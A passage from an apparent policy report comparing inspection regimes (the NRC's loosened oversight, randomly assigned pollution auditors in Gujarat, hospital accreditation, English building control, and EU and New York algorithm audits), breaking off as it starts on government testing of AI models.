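Congress designed the NRC to be independent of the president. It has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, no more than three of them from the same party, and by law the president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Critics thought this independence protected an overly cautious agency. Trump noted in his order that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. High construction costs are another reason for that record, but the complaint had support in both parties. The ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed in 2024, had already directed the agency to work efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

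The order went much further, telling the NRC to cut staff, decide on new reactors within 18 months, and rewrite its regulations with help from the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. According to Nilsen, the budget office can now review and approve reactor safety rules, which the NRC used to issue on its own authority.

In June 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a cause. Hanson was the first commissioner dismissed since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman told reporters that organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of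 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

The Supreme Court removed most of the remaining protection a year later. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that presidents may dismiss the heads of such agencies without a reason (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). The majority argued that officials who use the president's power should answer to the president, who answers to voters. The case concerned a trade commissioner, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. Commissioners now know that a president could fire them for an unwelcome safety decision, even if no president ever threatens to. Ho Nieh, whom Trump appointed chairman of the NRC in January 2026, still defends its autonomy. Weeks before the ruling, Nieh argued that "independence does not mean isolation"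 and that growing demand for power required faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*).

The agency has also lost many of its experts. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) found a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026. A budget proposal described in FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* would cut another 196 posts, or 7 per cent, which implies a workforce of about 2,800 and means the agency has already lost roughly a sixth of its staff. Governments that build AI auditing teams on the scale of nuclear regulators, as Stein and colleagues suggest, could lose staff in the same way. Most of those who left the NRC retired voluntarily, and GAO also mentions competition from industry. Congress had given the NRC new powers to recruit and keep staff, but by July 2026 the agency had used them only to pay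 18 employees a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses.

### Fewer inspections

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest change to inspections since the present system began. Together with earlier changes and cuts to security inspections, it reduces the standard programme by 38 per cent, from about 2,010 hours a year at a typical site to 1,245. The two resident inspectors stay, but specialists will visit less:

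| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering team inspection | Every year | Every three years |
| Team review of how the plant finds and fixes its problems | Every two years | Every three years, with a smaller team and narrower scope |
| Cybersecurity inspection | Every two years | Every three years |
| Mock attacks to test security | Led by the NRC | Led by the operator from 2028, with the NRC observing |

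Resident inspectors, who have the closest daily contact with the company, will take over some of the specialists' work, so fewer outsiders will come to question their view. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC will also watch the company run its own mock attacks instead of running them itself.

The agency has also raised the threshold for a formal finding. Operators must still correct smaller problems, but Commissioner Bradley Crowell, a Biden appointee, warns in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that some problems the NRC used to publish will now appear only in a company's internal records. Crowell approved most of the changes but wanted to keep an engineering inspection every year, while the commission chose one every three years.

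King, the NRC's senior staff official, defends the cuts by citing the industry's record. Events that made core damage noticeably more likely have fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000, and emergency reactor shutdowns by about half. White, yellow and red findings were about 70 per cent rarer after 2015 than before. These large improvements justify some reallocation of inspectors' time, but they do not show how much inspection the plants need, because inspections may have helped to produce them. A good record can also miss a serious defect, as Davis-Besse's did until workers found the hole. Crowell adds that standard inspection hours rose to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012, so part of the improvement came while the NRC was inspecting more. The new programme has slightly more than half as many hours as that peak.

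An NRC employee who spoke anonymously to Nilsen did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, because the industry takes safety seriously, but warned that inspectors could miss problems. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, thought reductions could be reasonable if the agency checked their effects carefully.

Checking those effects will be difficult, because so much is changing at once. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats counted 27 sets of rule changes under Trump's order and asked whether anyone had assessed their combined effect on safety. The NRC is also narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that has reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s. Under a rule published in November, the panel would no longer have to review applications to extend a plant's licence,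 according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

The commissioners have asked for an assessment of the combined changes by December 2028 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They can restore inspections if safety declines, though experienced inspectors who have left will be hard to replace. After the assessment, the staff will consider whether to update the NRC's agreement with INPO. Relying more on INPO would save public money, but a weaker NRC would make it easier for plant managers to resist their peers, as Peach Bottom's managers did until the NRC closed the plant.

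## Factories, hospitals and buildings: what changes when the inspected party chooses the inspector

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when factories stop choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. A lottery decided which factories would change, so the results are much easier to interpret than comparisons of medical devices or credit ratings. American hospitals and most English builders can choose between a private inspector and a public one. Nobody has run a similar experiment with hospitals or builders, but government re-inspections and a public inquiry have exposed weaknesses in both kinds of inspector.

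### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 factories. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's inspections were not working and ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an outside audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who spent about a day there in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to both the factory and the board.

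*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report and close a factory that submitted no report.

Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some people in the trade said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. But visiting a typical textile factory three times and sending the samples to a laboratory cost about 40,000, so auditors who charged the market price were probably skipping measurements and making up the results. The board's officials distrusted the reports and barely looked at them. Factory owners then asked the court to abolish the audits on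 the grounds that the board was ignoring them, but they lost.

### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly textile plants. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 233 of them entered a new system and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

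1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
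4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise re-checks at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' figures with independent ones under both systems.

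### Fewer false reports

The old system's faults were clearest in the readings of dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors hired by the factories reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good. The auditors gave even some very clean factories a reading near the limit, presumably because inventing a figure cost less than measuring one.

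| | Factory hires auditor | Researchers assign auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The last row compares auditors with re-checkers across eight pollutants. Under the old system, re-checkers found that 56 per cent of readings met the legal limits, while auditors reported that about 85 per cent did. The new system removed about four-fifths of that gap. Some false reporting continued, as the dust readings show.

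Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers assigned it than when a factory hired it, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms. This difference also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, since auditors who were unaware of their own bias could not have corrected it so easily when their pay changed.

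### Less pollution from the worst factories

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at factories from both groups. Average pollution was lower under the new system by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30.

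Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. They cut the most because an honest audit put them at much greater risk of serious penalties than moderate polluters. When the board's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10 per cent.

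The average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the high readings were genuine because the same factories had broken the rules before and their other samples were also bad.

A parallel experiment by the same four economists, published in 2018, doubled how often the board's own staff inspected some factories, but compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections went to factories chosen at random, whereas officials normally chose to visit the plants they suspected most. More public inspection was therefore a poor substitute for better information about which factories were polluting heavily.

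### Why the remedies need one another

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every factory in the new system got all four. Testing each one separately would have required many more factories. Two patterns suggest that pay for accuracy and re-checks may have mattered. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation under the new system when pay for accuracy began, but stayed flat under the old one. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a surprise re-check. Neither comparison was randomised, so other causes are possible.

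Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would have been weaker alone. Without re-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing results, or shared it with the factory. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still have attracted clients. At the old price, assigned auditors could not have afforded the laboratory work. Random assignment also makes bribery harder, though not impossible, because the factory does not know in advance who its auditor will be.

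Taking real measurements cost an auditor roughly 26,000 rupees more than inventing them. The higher fee exceeded the average market price by 21,000 rupees, which was less than that extra cost. A government that assigned auditors and re-checked their work but tried to keep audits cheap might therefore get invented figures again.

The results may not be the same everywhere. Fraud was so common in Gujarat that audits had far more room to improve than in a market where most auditors are honest. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so they did not test whether factories would agree to pay a levy. The trial lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

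Pollution is also unusually easy to re-check, because a second engineer can sample the same chimney and compare the results. But a financial auditor may need months to understand a company's books, so replacing the auditor every year would waste much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

Gujarat adopted part of the package in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the pollution board's new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and re-checks of their work. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors now receive a predetermined fee. Because the rule covers all audited factories, there is no comparison group, which makes it harder to tell whether the permanent system works as well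 as the trial did.

India has since put the idea into national law. Its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 created a register of environmental auditors, who receive their assignments at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules are unclear about who holds which powers and do too little for transparency, which could damage the auditors' credibility. Assignment remains rare elsewhere. The SEC never introduced it for credit ratings, though a proposal in California would have officials assign auditors to AI companies.

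### American hospitals and their second inspection

American hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, will pay for their patients' care. A state agency can inspect a hospital on the federal government's behalf, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor to inspect it instead. Most hospitals choose accreditation, usually by the Joint Commission, a non-profit. The government then generally accepts that the hospital meets its conditions.

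The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, uses re-checks much as the researchers in Gujarat did. It sends state teams to re-inspect some accredited hospitals, in what it calls validation surveys, and compares the teams' findings with the accreditor's.

GAO's *Medicare* (2004), the best-known analysis of these surveys, covers 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited and state teams re-inspected between 2000 and 2002. The state teams found serious deficiencies, such as inadequate nursing or poor infection control, in 157 of them. The Joint Commission had found no comparable problem at 123 of those 157 hospitals (78 per cent).

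The Joint Commission objected that the method was incomplete. The two inspections took place at different times, so a hospital might have corrected a problem the Commission had found by the time the state team arrived. The Commission also used its own standards, while the state teams used Medicare's. GAO counted only what the Commission missed, so its figures do not show how many problems the state teams missed. The hospitals also met 98 per cent of the Medicare conditions that the state teams checked.

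These objections are reasonable, but they do not fully explain the result. CMS staff had considered whether each deficiency was likely to have existed when the Commission visited, and discussed disputed cases with the Commission. In later years, state teams were supposed to arrive within 60 days, and most of the missed problems concerned hospital buildings, according to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*. A lapse in infection control could easily begin in that time, but a missing fire barrier was probably already missing when the Commission visited.

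More recent figures look better at first sight. The advocacy group NCHR cites a federal "disparity rate" of 46 per cent for hospitals. But this rate has a different denominator from GAO's 78 per cent. It divides the number of hospitals with missed deficiencies by all the hospitals re-inspected, including those where the state team found nothing seriously wrong. The comparable figure for GAO's sample is

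123 ÷ 500 ≈ 25 per cent.

The disparity rate has therefore risen. Accreditors may have become less thorough, but state teams may also have become stricter, or CMS may have re-inspected hospitals with more problems. GAO warned that the measure could be misleading. If state teams found serious deficiencies in only 50 of 500 hospitals and the accreditor had missed all of them, the disparity rate would still be only 10 per cent, which looks much better than 25 per cent. The results also arrive slowly, as CMS did not announce its report for the 2022 financial year until September 2025 (CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025)).

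Re-checks are of limited use if the government cannot act on the results. In 2004 CMS could not put the Joint Commission's hospital programme on probation, because federal law gave the Commission a special status. CMS had also cut the share of accredited hospitals it re-inspected from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Congress ended the special status in 2008. By then the Commission had switched from announced to unannounced inspections.

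CMS has also tried a different check, in which government inspectors watch the accreditor's team at work. HFM Magazine's *CMS to restart its validation redesign pilot for 2022* covers the trial. Watching the team removes the timing problem, but the team may be more careful than usual when it knows it is being watched.

NCHR also objects that accreditors sell consulting to the hospitals they inspect, a conflict of interest that American law has largely prohibited for financial auditors since 2002. In 2024 CMS proposed rules to limit such consulting.

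Despite the missed deficiencies, there is little sign that patients do worse in accredited hospitals. A 2018 study by Lam, Figueroa and colleagues in the medical journal BMJ compared about 4,400 hospitals, using the records of more than four million Medicare patients. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at hospitals inspected by states, a difference that was not statistically significant by the study's threshold. Death rates after surgery were the same. Slightly fewer medical patients were readmitted at accredited hospitals. Hospitals that rely on state inspection tend to be smaller and more rural, and the study could only partly adjust for such differences. Death rates may also depend far more on staff and equipment than on who inspects the hospital.

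### Building control in England

Building work in England must meet national regulations, and a building control inspector checks the plans and visits the site. Until the 1980s, local councils did most of this work. The Building Act 1984 allowed private inspectors to compete with them, and from 1997 the number of private firms grew. For most projects the developer can still choose between the council and a private firm, but only the council can take enforcement action.

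In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread through combustible cladding added during a recent refurbishment. The inspector who should have questioned the cladding worked for the local council, Kensington and Chelsea, which also owned the tower. The council's building control department issued the completion certificate in 2016.

Grenfell is therefore a failure of public inspection, but the public inquiry's final report in 2024 also blamed commercial pressure. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up in response, quotes the inquiry's finding that private inspectors "had a commercial incentive to acquire and retain clients", which conflicted with their duty to protect the public. Councils had a similar conflict because they competed for the same work. The inquiry also found that many builders and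 architects had come to regard building control mainly as a source of advice and help.

Competition can thus affect a public inspector as well as a private one, because a council that loses projects also loses fees. But Kensington also had a conflict of interest that didn't come from competition, because it was checking a refurbishment of its own property. Taking building control away from private firms would not have removed that conflict. The inquiry asked the government to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do building control, and whether a national authority should take over the work. According to the Building Control Independent Panel, the inquiry raised the second question mainly because of failures by local authorities.

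The panel found that clients could still influence how closely inspectors checked most buildings. In 2012 and 2013 the government had removed several requirements for builders to notify the council during construction, which made the number of visits more negotiable. Some inspectors visited new houses or extensions only after the work was complete, when structural defects were hard to see. Private firms could set fees too low to cover proper inspections, and councils could not always recover the cost of enforcement.

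The division of powers made this worse, because a private inspector who finds a serious breach has to hand the project back to the council for formal action. The panel heard that some firms delayed doing so to avoid upsetting a client, and that councils then received difficult projects late and without warning.

Parliament has already ended the choice of inspector for high-rise homes. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, a national Building Safety Regulator acts as the building control authority for higher-risk buildings, which Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) defines as buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes. The regulator struggled with the workload, and its decisions on new projects often took far longer than the 12 weeks the government had planned. Europe had a similar problem after it raised its standards for device certifiers.

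In May 2026 the panel recommended ending developers' choice of inspector for all other buildings too. Fewer, larger public bodies would take over building control from about 250 councils. They would assign each project to an inspector according to competence, capacity and risk, and would issue the completion certificate themselves. Private firms could still do inspections. The panel also favoured set fees and asked the government to consider compulsory inspections at key stages, so that inspectors could not win work by offering fewer inspections.

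Like the Gujarat system, the proposal would stop clients from choosing their inspector or setting the price. But officials would pick a suitable inspector rather than assign one at random, which makes sense when a hospital needs different expertise from a house extension. This would also give officials discretion they could misuse. The panel's preferred design addresses one such risk by barring the public bodies from carrying out routine inspections, so they could not favour their own staff when assigning work.

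During a transition lasting several years, developers could still name the inspector they preferred, but the public body would decide. The panel feared that faster change would disrupt housebuilding and overload a shrinking workforce. If officials usually granted these requests, however, inspectors would still have a reason to please developers.

Developers of most buildings below the high-rise threshold can still choose who inspects them, and the government has not decided whether to end that choice. Its initial response, the UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), accepted the panel's overall diagnosis and promised further analysis, with consultation where required. In October a minister said that a full response would come "in due course" and that £55 million was already available to expand the workforce (UK Parliament's *Sewers* (2026)).

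## Online platforms and hiring software: early legally required audits of algorithms

The European Union and New York City both require some companies to pay outside auditors to examine their algorithms. The EU's rules cover the largest online platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok, and New York's cover software that employers use to choose between job applicants. The companies choose their own auditors, as with most building control in England. Building inspectors can consult detailed regulations, but auditors of algorithms have often had to work out for themselves what a legal duty means and how to test whether a company has met it.

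### A yearly audit for the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on illegal and harmful material online. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission had designated 28 of these services by the end of August 2026 (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). Each must assess every year whether it creates "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take effective measures against them. They also have narrower duties, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements.

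Article 37 requires each platform to hire an independent organisation, at its own expense, to audit its compliance at least once a year. The platform must give the auditor all relevant data, and the fee may not depend on the result. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform publishes the report and must follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. The Commission ultimately decides whether a platform has broken the law, and can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. No public body inspects these auditors the way the PCAOB inspects auditors of company accounts.

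The auditors, most of them accounting firms, aim for "reasonable assurance", as they would for a company's accounts. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that in the first round, published at the end of 2024, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* points out that these firms' experience is mainly in financial and sustainability reporting, which does not necessarily prepare them to judge how a platform works.

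### Results of the first rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in how they are perceived, but its figures come from published reports.

| | Published in late 2024 | Published in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall verdict negative | 16 | 19 |
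| Overall verdict positive or positive with comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall verdict | 2 | 2 |
| Duties judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties judged negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall verdicts reveal very little, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole verdict negative. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties. If each of them had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one would be

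1 − 0.94⁷⁵ ≈ 99 per cent.

The figures for individual duties are more useful, but they leave out the duties that auditors declined to judge. In the first round, auditors declined to judge several duties at nine of the 19 platforms, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). In the second, auditors reached no conclusion on the main duty to assess systemic risks in 18 per cent of the reports that covered it.

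Differences in method also affect the figures. Wikipedia received no negative conclusions in the first round but the largest share of them in the second. Its auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG then applied each grade to every duty in the article, so one fault could count several times.

Two more platforms, XNXX and the online marketplace Temu, had not published an audit by December 2025. In 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for a risk assessment that relied on general information about e-commerce instead of examining Temu's own service, according to Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). The third round of audits is still coming out.

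### Where the auditor and the Commission examined the same duty

The Commission has investigated compliance with some of the duties that the auditors were supposed to check. Its findings on Facebook, Pornhub and Stripchat are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them.

| Platform and duty | Hired auditor | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X: honest design, advertising archive, data for researchers | BDO, 2025: no conclusion | Breach of all three, December 2025 |
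| Facebook: assessing systemic risks | EY, 2024: no conclusion | Assessment of risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", 2026 |
| Pornhub: protecting minors | FTI, 2025: negative | Breach, March 2026 |
| Stripchat: protecting minors | 2025: every published conclusion positive | Breach, March 2026 |

BDO rated X's compliance with 51 of its 75 duties as positive or positive with comments. For another 14, X reported that no relevant event had occurred in the ten months the audit covered, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures. One of the 14 was the duty to suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal material.

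BDO reached no conclusion on the remaining ten duties, because the Commission was investigating them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users and that its advertising archive was unreliable. The third breach concerned researchers' access to data. PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* lists the three articles X breached, all of which are among the duties BDO had not judged.

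X also seems to have used an audit in its defence. In the full text of its decision, the European Commission (2026) responds to a claim about the independent audit's conclusions before finding that X had breached the rules on its advertising archive.

A year earlier, FTI did audit the duties under investigation. It gave X negative conclusions on assessing and reducing systemic risks, and X then replaced it with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons, but a platform's freedom to drop a critical auditor creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing. Pornhub, however, kept FTI after a negative conclusion on protecting minors and received another in 2026.

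The audits of Pornhub and Stripchat are the clearest sign so far that the result can depend on the auditor. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*, reports that the Commission preliminarily found that neither site had assessed the risks to minors thoroughly enough. FTI had already faulted Pornhub, whereas Stripchat was the only platform in the second round with a fully positive result. However, KPMG does not list the duties that Stripchat's audit covered, so the auditor may not have examined exactly what the Commission did.

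The Commission also fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In the first round of audits, the open investigation had prevented AliExpress's auditor from reaching a full overall opinion. FTI's 2026 audit came too late to warn the Commission but agreed with it, concluding that AliExpress had not shown that its safeguards worked well enough (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026).

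Auditors who decline to judge a duty under investigation argue that the Commission may hold confidential evidence they have not seen. A trade group of large accounting firms set out this approach in guidance before the first round of audits. The argument has some logic, because auditors who promise reasonable assurance need sufficient evidence, and the confidential evidence might contradict their conclusion. Holznagel replies that the law does not exempt duties under investigation and that EY itself reported that Facebook cooperated fully.

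Holznagel's position is more convincing. An auditor could report its findings and add that the Commission might know more, and FTI has shown that auditors can judge such duties. When auditors decline to judge them, the public gets no independent opinion on the duties most likely to have been breached. The practice continues in the third round. Scott and Jahangir report that KPMG left out several of TikTok's duties, including its protection of minors, and that Deloitte left out seven areas at the online retailer Shein.

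### Auditing without settled benchmarks

Many of the DSA's duties use words such as "timely" or "frequently" without defining them. Auditors must say which criteria they applied, but EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. EY copied the text of the law into its report as the criterion and added Meta's own definition where there was one. Facebook defined a timely decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours, and posting illegal content frequently as doing so at least seven times in a year. X was also responsible for interpreting its duties and setting benchmarks for BDO's audit.

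An auditor who accepts a company's definitions may end up checking only whether the company follows its own rules. Holznagel gives the example of the duty to offer users a feed that is not based on profiling. Campaigners complained that this setting did not stay on in Facebook and Instagram. EY did not mention the problem because, according to Holznagel, it had never asked whether the law required an effective choice. KPMG also found that many of the companies' own benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to test.

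Systemic risks are even harder to audit, because nobody has established how much risk to children or elections is acceptable. Auditors mostly examined the platform's process for assessing these risks. At YouTube, EY inspected how the company scored the likelihood and severity of each risk, but its report gives no sign that EY formed its own view of what the risks were. A company with a thorough process could pass such an audit and still overlook its most serious risk.

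The auditors were also reluctant to judge algorithms. EY's report on YouTube offers no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and the reports by KPMG and Deloitte contain similar statements. The law entitles auditors to the data they need, so lack of access does not explain this reluctance. The Commission's rules require auditors to test an algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance. Holznagel thinks that published research and whistleblowers' accounts already gave them enough reason to doubt compliance.

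In the second round, no platform received a negative conclusion on the specific duties for recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. Those duties mainly require platforms to explain their recommendations and offer an alternative. The vaguer duty on systemic risks covers whether the recommendations harm people. Sarah K reports that the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram concern such harm, including from endless scrolling and highly personalised recommendations.

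Auditors can develop their own benchmarks. To judge whether X's terms of service were clear, FTI applied standard readability tests and published the threshold it used. But FTI's report was one of only two in the first round that did not follow the accounting profession's usual standard for such work, and KPMG could not tell which standard FTI had used. This made FTI's report, the most critical one, harder to compare with the others. Raji and colleagues found in 2022 that nearly all the established audit schemes they surveyed had specific standards. They warned that vague standards could turn audits into rubber stamps, as had happened with some certificates of corporate social responsibility.

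### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, specifies much more exactly what an auditor must measure. Employers that use certain hiring or promotion software must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

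The main weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, this means the software's score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a human decision. An employer can conclude that its managers give the score less weight than that, and it does not have to report this to anyone.

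For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. An employer without an audit may not use such software or may have decided that the law does not cover it, so these figures do not show how many employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

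Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided they did not need to publish. The penalties give such employers little reason to publish. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) lists fines of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim.

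The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks. The city had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

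The city also relied largely on complaints and received only two about hiring software in those two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, especially if the employer has not posted the required notice. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The Commission names the platforms that need an audit, so platforms cannot quietly exempt themselves, but their auditors have no agreed tests to apply. New York's auditors, by contrast, have an exact calculation to perform, but few employers publish the results.

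### The case for starting early

Supporters of early audits can argue that auditors only learn to test algorithms by doing it, and that waiting for perfect standards would leave platforms unchecked. The DSA audits have produced some useful records. Facebook's definitions of "timely" and "frequently" are now public, so regulators and researchers can challenge them. Most second-round reports also include a table of conclusions for each duty, which makes the reports easier to compare. The Commission used AliExpress's risk assessments for 2023 and 2024 as evidence against it, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros por infringir*, although AliExpress had written them itself.

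Some benchmarks are also becoming clearer. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which state, for example, that asking users to give their own age is not an adequate age check. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines. This supports starting audits before every standard is settled, although the regulator, not the auditors, wrote this benchmark. Researchers are also working on audit methods. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines how auditors could sample a platform's content and assess whether it is legal.

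Repeating risk assessments does not always improve the records, because companies sometimes change their methods. Meta merged its assessments for Facebook and Instagram in 2026 and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Pornhub and others also changed their scoring, which has made it harder to compare one year with the next. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to also report results under the old method for a year after any change.

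The audits will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties. Its auditor will have to judge whether OpenAI has properly assessed the chatbot's effects on minors and on users' mental well-being, and there are even fewer settled tests for these effects than for those of social media. Auditors of AI developers under an Illinois law, described in a later section, will face a similar problem.

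## Governments that test AI models themselves

Britain and the United States have government teams that test advanced AI models before companies release them, but neither team can force a company to hand over a model. The European Union's AI Office has been able to demand access since August 2026, but it is still preparing to run its own tests. In November two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would make companies submit their most capable models before release to the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence service.

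| Public tester | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it keep a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|
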